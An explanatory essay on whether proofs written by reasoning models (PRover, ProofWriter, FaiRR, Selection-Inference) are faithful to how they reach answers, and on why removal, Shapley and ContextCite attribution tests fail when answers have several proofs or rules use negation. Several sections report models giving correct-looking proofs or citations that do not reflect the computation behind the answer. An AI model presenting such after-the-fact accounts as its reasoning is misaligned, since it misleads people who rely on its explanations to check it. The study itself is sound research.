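A proof is correct if each of its steps follows, and faithful if it reports how the model reached its answer. A proof can have either property without the other. Suppose that, in the squirrel puzzle, a model takes the shortcut through the young tiger but writes out the lion's proof in full. That proof is correct but not faithful. If the model instead wrote "The tiger is young and the lion sees the squirrel, so the squirrel is green", the proof would be faithful but invalid. A comparison with known proofs would give the first model full marks and the second none. A removal test would give both models the same result, because their answers depend on the theory in the same way.

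The accuracy figures for PRover and ProofWriter all measure correctness. Whether the proofs are faithful depends on how each system connects its proof to its answer.

In PRover, the proof is only loosely connected to the answer. The model's three heads share an encoder, but the answer head never receives the output of the node and edge heads, so deleting those two after training would leave every answer unchanged. At depth 5, the model answered 99.3% of the questions correctly but gave a correct proof for only 65.1%, so for about a third of them it gave the right answer with an incorrect proof.

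Saha and colleagues acknowledge that a different design could predict the answer from the proof. They point out that when their own model's proof is correct, its answer almost always is too. But the model's answers are so accurate that this would nearly always happen even if the two outputs were unrelated. In that case, about 120 of the 20,192 test questions would have a correct proof and a wrong answer. The actual number is close to zero, so there is some link between them, but it could be only that hard questions cause errors in both.

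PRover's training provides better evidence of a link between its proofs and its answers. When Saha and colleagues trained it only on questions that need no reasoning, it scored about 15 points higher than the RuleTaker model on the test set with depths up to 5. Learning to produce proofs had changed the shared encoder in a way that improved the answers. The answers and proofs therefore plausibly share some internal computation, but this result can't show that a particular proof describes how the model reached a particular answer.

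Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Graph Reasoning for Natural Proof Generation*, tried to tie answers more closely to proofs. Their model predicts a proof and then scores each possible answer partly by how well it fits that proof. Proof accuracy at depth 5 rose to 72.2%, but answer accuracy at that depth was 100%, so for more than a quarter of the questions the model still reached the right answer with a faulty proof. The model can bypass the proof because part of each answer's score comes directly from the summary of the whole input.

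The all-at-once ProofWriter writes its answer before its proof. It produces text from left to right, and each word can depend only on the input and the words already written, so the answer can't depend on the written proof. The model may still have worked through something like the proof internally before it wrote "True", but the text doesn't guarantee that. In one test of the smaller version, again trained up to depth 3, 98.9% of the answers at depth 5 were right, but only 24.4% of the proofs were. Sanyal, Singh and Ren (2022), in *FaiRR*, take this gap as a sign that the answers and proofs come from different processes. Some of the failed proofs may have been nearly right, but a model that depended on its proofs could hardly have scored 98.9%.

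Tafjord and colleagues agree that all-at-once proofs are written after the fact, and they suggest a partial remedy. Since the proof includes its intermediate conclusions, a tester can check each step by giving the model only the sentences cited for that step and asking whether the conclusion follows. When the model had trained on depth 5, nearly all of its correct proofs passed. When it had trained only up to depth 3, 27.4% of its depth-5 proofs were correct, but only about half of those (13.8% of the total) had every step confirmed. Because the model answers one-step questions almost perfectly, Tafjord and colleagues attribute the failures to wrong intermediate conclusions, which the usual scoring ignores. Even when a proof passes, the test shows only that the model confirms each step when tested on it, and the model may have reached its answer some other way.

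Tafjord and colleagues make the stronger claim that the iterative form's proofs are faithful by definition. This is true of the sequence of steps, since nothing else in the system produces an answer. The program finds "Bob is green" on the list only because the model derived it in an earlier run, and the proof shows that run.

The claim is weaker within a single step. In each run, the model receives the whole theory and everything it has derived so far, and it writes the conclusion before the sentences that are supposed to support it. In one of the paper's examples, it receives 27 sentences, writes "The cow is rough", and then cites two of them: the cow likes the bald eagle, and anything that likes the bald eagle is rough. The citation is correct, but it has the same relation to the conclusion as an all-at-once proof has to its answer, and the other 25 sentences were also in the input.

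Sanyal and colleagues give a small example of how this can go wrong. They replaced the names in the puzzles with names that were not in the iterative ProofWriter's training data, and selected theories where it then made errors. They cut one of these down to two sentences, "If someone is blue then they are quiet" and "Chris is blue". The model correctly concluded that Chris is quiet. When they put back a third sentence, "Steve is blue", the model concluded that Dave is quiet, citing the same two sentences as before. None of the three sentences mentions Dave. The name is common in the training puzzles, which is probably why the model produced it.

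In reverse, this example is a removal test on a single step of a written proof, and it is the closest thing to the missing comparison between the two methods. The problem is that the sentence about Steve changed the output, but the proof didn't cite it. A different conclusion alone would have been harmless, because "Steve is quiet" follows from the longer theory and the model may write any conclusion that follows. The examples show that an iterative proof can leave out a sentence that affected the output. They can't show how often this happens on ordinary puzzles, because Sanyal and colleagues checked only a few errors by hand, all on unfamiliar names.

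Researchers have also begun to look for the parts of a network that carry out a single deductive step. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies attention heads (components that move information between words) that matter for three parts of such a step. Switching off all of these heads cut the models' reasoning ability to nearly zero, but the models kept writing in the format of a step-by-step argument, so text can look like a proof even when the model that wrote it can barely reason.

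### Separating the choice of premises from the inference

Two later systems restrict the model's input when it draws a conclusion, so that uncited sentences can't influence it at that point. Sanyal and colleagues' own system, FaiRR, splits each step among three separately trained networks. The first picks a rule, the second picks facts to use with it, and the third receives only those sentences and writes the conclusion. The proof is a record of what the first two networks picked. On puzzles with unfamiliar names, FaiRR got 96.8% of the answers right, compared with 89.6% for the iterative ProofWriter.

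In *Selection-Inference*, Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022) applied the same idea to a general language model with 7 billion parameters, without training it on the task. They showed it five worked examples and ran it in two alternating roles. The first role scores every sentence in the theory and passes the highest-scoring ones to the second, so the model can't make up a premise. In the second role, the model sees only those sentences, not the question, and writes what follows from them. Over ten reasoning tasks, this got 58.75% of the answers right, compared with 41.32% when the same model wrote a chain of thought before answering. Creswell and colleagues call their proofs causal and class PRover's with explanations that a model produces alongside or after its answer.

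The separation makes these proofs more trustworthy than PRover's. If the inference step never received "Steve is blue", that sentence could have affected the conclusion only through the choice of premises. But how the model chooses premises stays hidden, as it does in the snippet-selecting models that DeYoung and colleagues exempted from their tests. The network that chooses them could reach an answer by a shortcut and then pick sentences that lead to it.

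The inference step also may not use every sentence it receives. It might produce "Bob is rough" from the rule about big people and the name Bob, without using the fact that Bob is big. The separation rules out the unselected sentences as direct sources of a conclusion, but it doesn't show which of the selected sentences were needed. A removal test could check this by deleting the selected sentences one at a time, which would take only a few extra runs per step because each step receives only a few sentences.

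## When an answer has more than one proof

Deleting sentences one at a time can miss everything when the theory offers a second way to reach the answer. Take the theory "Bob is big. Big people are rough." and add a sentence that gives away the conclusion:

- F: "Bob is rough."
- A: "Bob is big."
- R: "Big people are rough."

The statement to judge is "Bob is rough". A flawless reasoner can get it directly from F or derive it from A and R. If the tester deletes F, the derivation still works, and if the tester deletes A or R, F remains. No single deletion changes the answer, so the map is blank. The answer still comes from the theory, since a flawless reasoner with none of these sentences would answer "false".

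### Why only shared sentences cause a flip

The same thing happens in every theory whose proofs have no sentence in common. In a monotonic logic, where adding sentences never cancels a conclusion, an exact rule tells us which single deletions matter:

Suppose a theory proves a statement. Deleting a sentence *s* from the theory makes the statement unprovable exactly when *s* belongs to every minimal proof.

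The argument has two halves.

1. Suppose some minimal proof doesn't contain *s*. Deleting *s* leaves that proof whole, and the other sentences can't cancel its conclusion because the logic is monotonic. So the statement still follows.
2. Suppose every minimal proof contains *s*, but the statement somehow still follows after *s* is gone. Take the remaining sentences and keep dropping any that the statement can do without. The theory is finite, so this has to stop, and it stops at a minimal proof. That proof doesn't contain *s*, which contradicts the assumption. So the statement no longer follows.

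Only the first half needs the logic to be monotonic, and it fails once rules contain negation.

This rule justifies Clark and colleagues' definition of a critical sentence as one that appears in every proof. Some of the proofs they recorded may include unnecessary steps, but these don't change which sentences are critical. Every proof contains a minimal proof, so a sentence that all the minimal proofs share is also in all the longer ones.

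If the proofs overlap, a flawless reasoner changes its answer only when a sentence they share is removed. Suppose the input says that Bob is big, Bob is heavy, big people are rough, heavy people are rough, and rough people are green. "Bob is green" then has two proofs, and the only sentence they share is the rule that rough people are green. The map would show only that rule and no fact about Bob. This is arguably worse than a blank map, because a reader may not notice that anything is missing.

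The definition also affects how to read the scores from Clark and colleagues' experiment. It counts a sentence that appears in one proof but not in another as irrelevant, so the recall of 86.9% covers only sentences that appear in every proof. If a model's answer flipped after the tester deleted F, the flip would count as a mistake, since Bob is still rough. But it would also show that the model had depended on F and couldn't fall back on the derivation.

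### How many sentences the tester has to delete

The same argument works for deleting several sentences at once. The statement loses its last proof exactly when the deleted group contains at least one sentence from each minimal proof. The minimal proofs of "Bob is rough" are {F} and {A, R}, so the smallest groups that flip the answer are {F, A} and {F, R}. Deleting only A and R doesn't change the answer, because F still proves the statement.

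Mathematicians call a group like this a hitting set, because it hits every set in a collection. Nobody knows a method that finds the smallest one quickly in all cases. Trying the possibilities one by one soon becomes expensive, as the numbers for a theory of 19 sentences (the average in Clark and colleagues' experiment) show:

| What the tester deletes | Runs per question |
|---|---|
| One sentence | 19 |
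| Every pair | 171 |
| Every group of three | 969 |
| Every possible subset | 524,288 |

Testing every pair of sentences for all 5,904 of their questions would take about a million runs, which is feasible for a model of this size, while testing every subset would take about three billion. Testing pairs is enough only when deleting two sentences can break every proof. If an answer has three entirely separate proofs, deleting any two sentences leaves at least one proof intact.

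When the tester already knows the proofs, as with these puzzles, a program can work out the smallest hitting sets from them, so the tester can delete only those sets and doesn't need to search. For "Bob is rough", that takes two extra runs.

### How often answers have several proofs

In *MULTIPROVER*, Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2021) counted the proofs in Clark and colleagues' datasets. In the dataset with questions up to depth 5, about 13% have more than one proof. The share rises from 7.2% at depth 0 to 23.1% at depth 5, probably because each extra step can add an alternative. In the training portion, questions have between 1 and 1,350 proofs, with a median of 1 and a mean of 1.45. Tafjord and colleagues mention that some questions in their version of the dataset have over 3,000.

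These counts follow different conventions. In MULTIPROVER's count, a proof is a graph of facts and rules. Questions with no successful proof also have entries, which record where the search fails, so the 13% includes statements that Clark and colleagues would have left out of their removal test. Tafjord and colleagues' graphs also contain the intermediate conclusions, which can distinguish proofs that would otherwise look the same. They had also regenerated the theories that contain negation to correct some errors, so the two counts are based partly on different puzzles.

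Neither count measures how many independent lines of evidence an answer has. If an answer needs three intermediate conclusions and the theory supports each in four ways, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 proofs. But if all 64 end with the same rule, deleting that rule alone flips the answer. The theories in MULTIPROVER's datasets have at most 25 sentences, so even a question with 1,350 proofs can have no more than 25 that share no sentences.

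Proofs of the same answer often seem to overlap. Saha and colleagues found that in about 75% of the questions with four proofs, all four share at least one sentence and one connection. A removal test would find the shared sentence on those questions, so having several proofs leaves the test with no sentences to find on fewer than 13% of questions overall. On the other questions with several proofs, the test still misses part of the evidence. If an answer has two different minimal proofs, each contains a sentence that the other lacks, so removing at least one sentence of whichever proof the model used won't flip the answer.

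### Models that write out every proof

A model that writes out one proof has to choose which to give when a question has several. PRover was trained on a single proof per question. Tafjord and colleagues trained on the shortest proof, picking at random when several were equally short. A model trained this way learns to write F as its proof that Bob is rough, whether or not it reached the answer through F.

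MULTIPROVER extends PRover to generate up to three proofs per question, which is enough for 98% of the questions. Taking PRover's three best proofs every time doesn't work because most questions have only one proof. About two thirds of the proofs it gives are then wrong, and it never gets a question completely right.

Saha and colleagues tried two designs. The multilabel version keeps PRover's network but gives each sentence and connection three probabilities, one for each possible proof, and produces all the proofs at once. The iterative version produces one proof, feeds its internal representation of that proof through further layers to produce the next, and stops when it produces an empty one. Because it builds each proof on the earlier ones, it can use the parts they share.

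Training needs some care because a set of proofs has no natural order. For "Bob is rough", a model that puts {A, R} first and {F} second is just as right as one that does the reverse. Saha and colleagues therefore tried every way of pairing the predicted proofs with the correct ones and penalized the model only for the best pairing:

loss = min over π of Σ error(predicted proof *i*, correct proof π(*i*))

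Here π is a pairing, and the sum runs over the model's proofs. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing efficiently, which gives the Hungarian loss its name.

The results below are for the test set with depths up to 5. Precision is the share of a model's proofs that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct proofs that the model found. Both are averaged over questions.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Answer and all proofs right |
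|---|---|---|---|
| PRover | 87.1% | 84.0% | 81.2% |
| PRover, three best proofs | 33.3% | 86.7% | 0% |
| MULTIPROVER, multilabel | 87.2% | 87.3% | 83.8% |
| MULTIPROVER, iterative | 89.1% | 89.0% | 85.5% |

The iterative version is clearly better than PRover, but not necessarily because it finds second proofs. A model that wrote exactly one correct proof for every question would have a recall of 92%, which is higher than MULTIPROVER's. MULTIPROVER also beat PRover on the hand-written puzzles about birds and electric circuits, where every question has exactly one proof (81.8% fully right against 80.7%), so some of the improvement must come from writing better first proofs.

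A complete list of proofs also doesn't show which sentences a model relied on. Saha and colleagues show a case where one proof just looks up a stated fact and the others are much longer. PRover gives the lookup, and they argue that MULTIPROVER makes the reasoning more transparent by giving the long proofs too. The long proofs do make clearer what follows from the theory, but when a model lists both {F} and {A, R}, a reader still doesn't know which of them led it to answer "true". The list is more useful for planning the removal test, since it identifies which groups of sentences to delete.

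### Averaging over many deletions

Another way around the problem is to look at what each sentence contributes when some of the others are missing. The Shapley value does this systematically. It comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. For the theory about Bob, start with no sentences, add them one at a time, and credit the sentence whose arrival makes the statement provable. The Shapley value of a sentence is its average credit over all possible orders. Three sentences have six orders:

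| Order of adding | Sentence that gets the credit |
|---|---|
| F, A, R | F |
| F, R, A | F |
| A, F, R | F |
| R, F, A | F |
| A, R, F | R |
| R, A, F | A |

F gets the credit in four of the six orders, so its value is 2/3. A and R get 1/6 each. The values add up to 1, which is the difference between the result with the full theory and the result with no sentences, whereas the leave-one-out scores are all 0.

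*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which three AI agents each supply the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one agent leaves the score at 14, so leave-one-out gives all three a score of 0. Each agent's Shapley value is 14/3, or about 4.7.

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proposes RISE, a method that credits a piece of text only with what the rest of the input can't supply. The paper objects to methods that over-reward repeated text or split the credit among near-copies. Applied strictly to the Bob theory, its standard gives F, A and R no credit, as leave-one-out does. This is a reasonable measure of how much unique information a sentence carries, but readers may take a zero to mean that the sentence is safe to delete, which is true of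 any one of the three but not of all of them together.

Exact Shapley values require the model's answer on every subset, which again takes 524,288 runs. Sampling random orders takes far fewer. With 100 orders, at about 19 runs each, the estimate for F would usually fall within 0.1 of 2/3.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, found a way to get by with fewer runs still. Their method has four steps:

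1. Delete a random selection of sentences from the input, with each sentence having an even chance of staying.
2. Measure the probability *p* that the model now gives to its original response, and convert it to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). This number can take any value, so a straight-line model fits it more easily than a probability, which has to stay between 0 and 1.
3. Repeat this many times, then fit a linear model that predicts the number from which sentences stayed. The linear model gives each sentence a weight and adds up the weights of those that are present.
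4. Use the weights as the scores.

The fitting method, called LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. This works well when only a few sentences matter. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the input has 98 sentences, but 32 random deletions were enough to fit the model, about a third as many as leave-one-out would take.

A simple version of this calculation on the Bob theory leaves out the penalty and sets the output to 1 when the statement follows and 0 when it doesn't. The statement always follows when F stays, but when F is removed, it follows only if A and R both stay, which happens a quarter of the time. So the weight of F is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. The statement follows three quarters of the time when A stays and half the time when A is removed, so the weight of A is 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. R has the same weight as A.

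These weights depend on how much of the theory the tester deletes. If the tester keeps each sentence with probability *q*, the weight of F is 1 − *q*² and the weights of A and R are each *q*(1 − *q*).

| Method | F | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random deletion, 95% of sentences stay | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Random deletion, 50% of sentences stay | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
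| Shapley value | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

As *q* approaches 1, the scores approach those of leave-one-out. Averaging the formulas over all values of *q* between 0 and 1 gives exactly the Shapley values. So these methods differ mainly in how much of the input is usually missing when they measure a sentence's effect. Liu and colleagues describe ContextCite as a way to approximate leave-one-out scores. That description is roughly right when each sentence contributes separately, but in the Bob theory the two methods give completely different results.

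ContextCite's linear model also can't represent this theory. It predicts an output of 1/2 when only A and R are present, although the statement follows from them, and 5/4 when all three sentences are present. In the Antarctica example, two sentences had most of the effect on the output, and deleting both had about the same effect as the two separate deletions added together. With Bob, deleting F or A alone has no effect but deleting both has the full effect, and no set of weights in a linear model can produce that pattern.

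The problem gets worse with more copies. If *k* sentences each state the answer, each has a weight of 1/2^(*k* − 1), which is 1/16 for five copies. A LASSO penalty could easily set weights that small to zero. By contrast, the Shapley value of each of the five is 1/5.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant only if deleting it changed the response's probability by at least a factor of two. They showed that a response usually depends on few such sentences, and used this result to justify a method that sets most weights to zero. But none of the three sentences about Bob is relevant by that measure, so an answer with a lot of redundant support would appear to depend on very little.

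The main experiments compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, attention weights and other baselines on summarization and two kinds of question answering, using two language models. They graded each method by how far the response's probability fell after the highest-scoring sentences were deleted, and by how well the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. ContextCite matched or beat the baselines with only 32 deletions. Both measures are good tests of whether the scores predict the model's behavior. But *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* points out that such measures also rely on removal, so they can't reveal a problem with removal itself. That paper is about another source of redundancy, the knowledge stored in a model's weights.

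### Deleting every copy of a fact

Real documents also repeat facts. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined long documents in which a chart's value may also appear in the text or the summary. For 19.5% of the questions tested from one benchmark, the document contained an exact copy of a needed fact outside the place the benchmark marks as evidence. Human reviewers then found copies that the original annotation had missed, which suggests that the true share is closer to a third. Over half of the questions about financial reports had a copy.

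Yuan and colleagues then ran a removal test, using gray boxes to cover evidence. Each model received six pages, including the marked evidence and its copy, and they looked only at questions the model had answered correctly. When they covered the marked evidence, between 76% and 94% of the answers stayed correct, depending on the model. When they covered every copy as well, only 20% to 53% stayed correct. For 41% to 56% of the correct answers, covering one place made no difference but covering all of them did. Boxes of the same size in random places changed far fewer answers, so the loss of visible text doesn't explain the result. Although the samples are small, with 25 to 32 questions per model, and two of the four models failed a validity check that the researchers had set in advance, the effect is large in all four.

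The same study ran ContextCite on a text version of these documents. When a fact had copies, the marked passage scored about a third as high as marked passages did when there were no copies. The copies together scored about as high as a single passage would have, as expected if credit is split between them.

Covering all the copies requires finding them first. Yuan and colleagues automated this by having a model write down the fact, search for passages that might state it, and check each one. This achieved 78% of the effect of covering all the copies identified by the annotation. A simpler rule that covered every passage containing the same number or phrase had at least as strong an effect, but it covered three times the area. The larger area matters because deleting enough of any document will eventually change the answer.

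Substitutes for a removed sentence are harder to find in rule puzzles. A search can find a second copy of a sales figure because the copy contains the same figure. But "Bob is big" and "Big people are rough" can together replace "Bob is rough", though neither repeats it, so the tester has to work out the proofs to find them.

In Yuan and colleagues' test, covering one copy of a fact checks whether the answer depends on that copy, and covering every copy checks whether it depends on the fact at all. They say that neither can show which copy the model read.

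### What no deletion can show

The same limit applies to the theory about Bob, and more deletions don't help. Consider five simple programs that could be judging "Bob is rough":

| Program | Delete F | Delete A | Delete F and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only looks for F | flips | stays | flips |
| Only derives from A and R | stays | flips | flips |
| Looks for F, and derives only if F is missing | stays | stays | flips |
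| Derives from A and R, and looks for F only if that fails | stays | stays | flips |
| Always answers "true" | stays | stays | stays |

Deleting one sentence at a time identifies the programs that have only one route. Deleting F and A together then separates the program that always answers "true" from the ones that have two routes. A tester can learn quite a lot this way about which routes a model can take.

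But the lookup-first and derive-first programs have identical rows, and still would if we added a column for every other deletion. Both answer "true" whenever the theory contains F, or both A and R, and "false" otherwise. Leave-one-out, group deletions, Shapley values and ContextCite all use only these answers, so they give the two programs the same scores. The Shapley value gives F two thirds of the credit in both programs, although the derive-first program never reads F when the whole theory is present.

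The soft form of the test has the same problem. A real network outputs probabilities, and one that looks up F might give slightly different probabilities from one that derives the answer. But a tester would still need an independent way to know which pattern of probabilities goes with which procedure.

Changing a sentence can reveal more than deleting it. Suppose the question is which team Bob is on, and the theory says that Bob is on the red team, that Bob is big, and that big people are on the red team. If the tester changes the first sentence to "Bob is on the blue team", the lookup-first program answers "blue" and the derive-first program answers "red". Abbas and colleagues use substitutions like this to find out whether a model took a fact from the retrieved text or from memory. They change the fact everywhere it appears in the text, whereas here the tester would change it in only one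 place.

Unlike the original, the altered theory contains a contradiction, and a model that detects it may respond in a way that shows little about how it handles consistent theories. In about a quarter of cases in Abbas and colleagues' experiments, the largest model tested gave an answer containing the changed value, the value from memory, and an objection to the source. Smaller models from the same family almost never gave such answers.

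### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers have debated a similar problem for decades. If a cause is something the effect wouldn't have happened without, then when two sufficient causes occur together, neither seems to be a cause. For example, if two stones hit a window at the same moment and either would have broken it, the window would still have broken if only one had hit it.

J. L. Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) defines a cause in a way that fits minimal proofs well. He suggested that what we call a cause is often an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient, or an INUS condition. "Bob is big" fits this description. It proves nothing alone, but {A, R} is enough to prove the statement and needs A, and the statement could also be true without {A, R} because of F. However, Mackie also required that no other sufficient condition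 be present on the occasion. In the Bob theory there always is one, so his definition, like the removal test, picks out neither F nor A.

David Lewis's *Causation* (1973) distinguishes preemption from symmetrical overdetermination. In preemption, one cause brings about the effect, and a backup would have done so if the first had been absent. Lewis thought the first was clearly the real cause. In symmetrical overdetermination, two events are equally good candidates for the cause, and Lewis set these cases aside because he had no firm opinion about them.

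Both kinds can occur in a program that judges "Bob is rough". F preempts the derivation in the lookup-first program, and the reverse happens in the derive-first program. If a program tried both routes at the same time and answered "true" if either succeeded, its answer would be overdetermined. This third program may well be the most realistic comparison for a neural network, which processes all the input sentences together and has no obvious reason to stop after finding F. Such a network might use both proofs rather than just one.

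Lewis handled preemption by looking at the events between cause and effect. The effect may not depend directly on the preempting cause, but it can depend on an intermediate event that depends on that cause. In the lookup-first program, the intermediate event is finding F and skipping the derivation. If someone erased the program's record of having found F just after it skipped the derivation, it would have neither the record nor a derivation, so it would answer "false". The same erasure would change nothing in the derive-first program, because that program never made such a record. An intervention partway through the computation can therefore distinguish two programs that no change to the theory's list of sentences could.

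### Evidence from inside the model

For a neural network, this means intervening on the model's internal activity. An experimenter could let the model process the whole theory normally through its early layers, then block its later layers from getting any information from F. If the answer flips, the model was still depending on F at that point, and the derivation wasn't available to replace it. If the answer flips only when the experimenter blocks A or R instead, the model was depending on the derivation.

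No published study seems to have done this for puzzles where the theory both states the answer and lets the model derive it. The closest work covers only parts of the problem. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* located attention heads that models need for deductive steps, but that doesn't show whether a model used them for an answer it could also look up. Abbas and colleagues cite a 2026 study by van Dort and Heuss, which examined the internals of an 8-billion-parameter model and found that the model chose its citations by shallow heuristics that ran in parallel with producing the answer. If written proofs work the same way, then when two proofs are available, the one a model writes would be weak evidence of which one it used.

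Redundancy would also complicate an internal test. If a network runs both routes in parallel, blocking one leaves the other working, and the answer stays the same, just as it does when the tester deletes a sentence. The experimenter would have to block both routes and compare the result with blocking each alone. Blocking F in the later layers could be too late, because the model may already have copied what it needs from F to other positions in the text. The answer could also change only because the intervention put the network into a state it never normally reaches.

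Puzzles with known proofs would be a good place to try this, because the experimenter can add or remove the second route. For example, one could train one model on theories where looking up the answer always works and another on theories where only derivation works, then check whether the internal test distinguishes the two models. Without such a check, it would be hard to know whether the test had found the route the model used or just a place where the model is easy to disrupt.

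## When the rules contain negation

In all the theories so far, deleting a sentence could destroy a proof but never create one. Deletion can create one when a rule has a condition such as "not abnormal". The puzzles of Clark and colleagues use a convention called negation as failure, which treats a statement's negation as true if the theory contains no proof of the statement. Someone therefore counts as "not abnormal" if the theory contains no proof that they are abnormal.

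Negation as failure makes a logic non-monotonic. A new sentence can complete a proof that someone is abnormal, and then any conclusion that needed "not abnormal" no longer follows. Deleting the sentence restores the conclusion, so a deletion can make a statement true. Clark and colleagues therefore ran their removal test only on theories without negation. *PRover* goes further, claiming that the test doesn't work at all when a theory has negation.

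### Colin and the ostriches

Clark and colleagues also tried their models on a well-known puzzle about birds, with six rules and seven facts. The rules amount to this:

- A bird that is not abnormal can fly.
- An ostrich is a bird, is abnormal and cannot fly (three rules).
- A wounded bird is abnormal.
- Anyone wounded cannot fly.

The facts include "Colin is a bird" and "Colin is wounded", so Colin is abnormal and "Colin can fly" is false. If the tester deletes "Colin is wounded", Colin is no longer abnormal, so the first rule applies and "Colin can fly" becomes true. A flawless reasoner's map for a false statement is always blank in a theory without negation, but here it shows "Colin is wounded".

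The word "not" has two meanings in this puzzle. "Not abnormal" is negation as failure, but "cannot fly" is what Clark and colleagues call hard negation, which needs a rule or a stated fact to establish it. When a puzzle mixes the two, a removal test may have no right answer. Suppose the tester deletes the rule that wounded birds are abnormal. The remaining rules imply both that Colin cannot fly, because he is wounded, and that he can, because nothing makes him abnormal. Clark and colleagues discarded contradictory theories when they generated their puzzles, but a single deletion can make a consistent theory contradictory.

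### The switch and the light bulb

A second puzzle describes an electric circuit. It has three facts: the circuit has a switch, the switch is on, and the circuit has a light bulb. Four of its six rules matter here:

1. If a circuit has a switch and the switch is on, the circuit is complete.
2. If a circuit does not have a switch, the circuit is complete.
3. If a circuit is complete, a current runs through it.
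4. If a current runs through a circuit that has a light bulb, the bulb is glowing.

"The light bulb is glowing" is true, and its only proof uses all three facts and rules 1, 3 and 4. Deleting "The switch is on" flips the answer, because the circuit then has a switch that isn't on, and neither rule 1 nor rule 2 completes it. But deleting "The circuit has a switch" changes nothing, because rule 2 now completes the circuit. So deleting a sentence can leave the answer unchanged even when that sentence is part of the answer's only proof.

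This looks like the problem of answers with two proofs, except that here the deletion creates the second proof. Deleting pairs can still help, because deleting "The circuit has a switch" and rule 2 together does cause a flip. However, deleting more sentences can also undo a flip. The bulb goes out when the tester deletes "The switch is on" and comes back on when the tester also deletes "The circuit has a switch". In a theory without negation, any larger deletion that includes a flip-causing one also causes a flip. A search for the smallest flip-causing group can use this to save time, but not when the theory contains negation.

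Averaging over deletions can even make a sentence that the only proof needs count as evidence against the answer. This happens when Shapley values are calculated for just the two facts about the switch, with the rest of the theory kept fixed. The bulb glows with both facts, with neither, and with only "The switch is on", but not with only "The circuit has a switch". Adding "The circuit has a switch" first turns the bulb off, and adding it second makes no difference. Its Shapley value is therefore −1/2, and the value of "The switch is on" is +1/2.

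### A sentence that the proof leaves out

The opposite mismatch takes only four sentences:

- "Erin is big."
- "Erin is round."
- "If Erin is big and not round then Erin is rough."
- "If Erin is not rough then Erin is kind."

Erin is round, so the first rule doesn't apply, and nothing in the theory proves that she is rough. The second rule therefore makes her kind. A proof in the usual form includes the second rule and the fact that "Erin is rough" has no proof, but it doesn't include "Erin is round". Yet if the tester deletes "Erin is round", the first rule makes Erin rough, and "Erin is kind" becomes false.

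With the circuit, this gives every combination of being in the proof and causing a flip:

| Sentence | In the recorded proof | Deletion flips the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "The switch is on" | yes | yes |
| "The circuit has a switch" | yes | no |
| "Erin is round" | no | yes |
| "Erin is big" | no | no |

If a tester scored these flips against the recorded proofs, a flawless reasoner would appear to make mistakes. It would seem to miss one of the six sentences used to prove that the bulb glows. For Erin, removing either of two sentences would flip its answer, and the tester would count one of them as irrelevant.

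### What the flips correspond to

*PRover*'s claim that removal doesn't work here is too strong. Testers can still delete a sentence from any theory and see whether the model's answer changes. With negation, they can no longer read the correct result for each deletion off the proofs, but they can find it by running a formal reasoner on the shortened theory, as Gaskell and colleagues did for the puzzles their network had altered. Clark and colleagues could have scored the negation half of their test set this way, leaving out deletions that create a contradiction. No published study seems to have done so.

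A different set of sentences can replace the proof. Call a set of sentences a guarantee if the answer follows from it together with any selection of the theory's other sentences, including none of them. The following rule then holds with or without negation:

Suppose an answer follows from a theory. Deleting a sentence *s* changes the answer exactly when *s* belongs to every guarantee.

The argument is short.

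1. Suppose some guarantee doesn't contain *s*. The theory without *s* consists of that guarantee and a selection of other sentences, so the answer still follows.
2. Suppose the answer still follows without *s*. Then all the sentences except *s* together form a guarantee, because the answer follows from them both with *s* and without it. So some guarantee doesn't contain *s*.

In a monotonic theory, every proof guarantees its conclusion whatever other sentences are added, so this reduces to the earlier rule about minimal proofs. With negation, some proofs don't guarantee their conclusions. For example, Rule 2 and the sentences after it prove that the bulb glows if they are the whole theory, but adding "The circuit has a switch" cancels that conclusion.

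The conclusion that the bulb glows has two smallest guarantees. One is the proof itself, and the other replaces "The circuit has a switch" with rule 2, so it works whether or not the circuit has a switch. The two share five sentences, which are exactly the ones whose deletion flips the answer. The conclusion that Erin is kind has one smallest guarantee, which consists of the rule about kindness and "Erin is round".

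*An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) surveys ways of explaining conclusions in answer set programming, a family of rule languages with negation as failure. One system it covers, UCOREXPLAIN, comes from a similar idea. It attaches an on-off control to each rule and looks for a set of rules that lead to the conclusion when switched on. The underlying theory leaves the other controls free, so such a set guarantees the conclusion whichever other rules are on. Checking this fully can mean considering every combination of the other rules, but UCOREXPLAIN uses a simpler, incomplete check.

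*PRover* aims for explanations that do more than match guarantees. A guarantee doesn't give the order of the steps, and it can include a sentence like "Erin is round", which only blocks a rule. But someone who wants to know what the answer depends on would presumably want to know about that sentence.

### How written proofs record what is missing

A proof that relies on negation has to record something that isn't in the theory. *PRover* uses a single extra node for this, so a proof that relies on both "not rough" and "not young" uses the same node for both. The network computes the node's vector from its summary of the whole input, because which statements have no proof depends on all the statements that do. At depth 5, the model correctly predicted whether the node belonged in the proof 95% of the time.

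When Saha, Ghosh and colleagues replaced this vector with a random one, the share of questions with exactly the right proof sentences fell from 89.2% to 83.1%. Answer accuracy didn't fall (it was 99.3% before the change and 99.5% after). So the model could answer correctly without a usable record of negation in its proofs, which fits with the weak link between its proofs and its answers.

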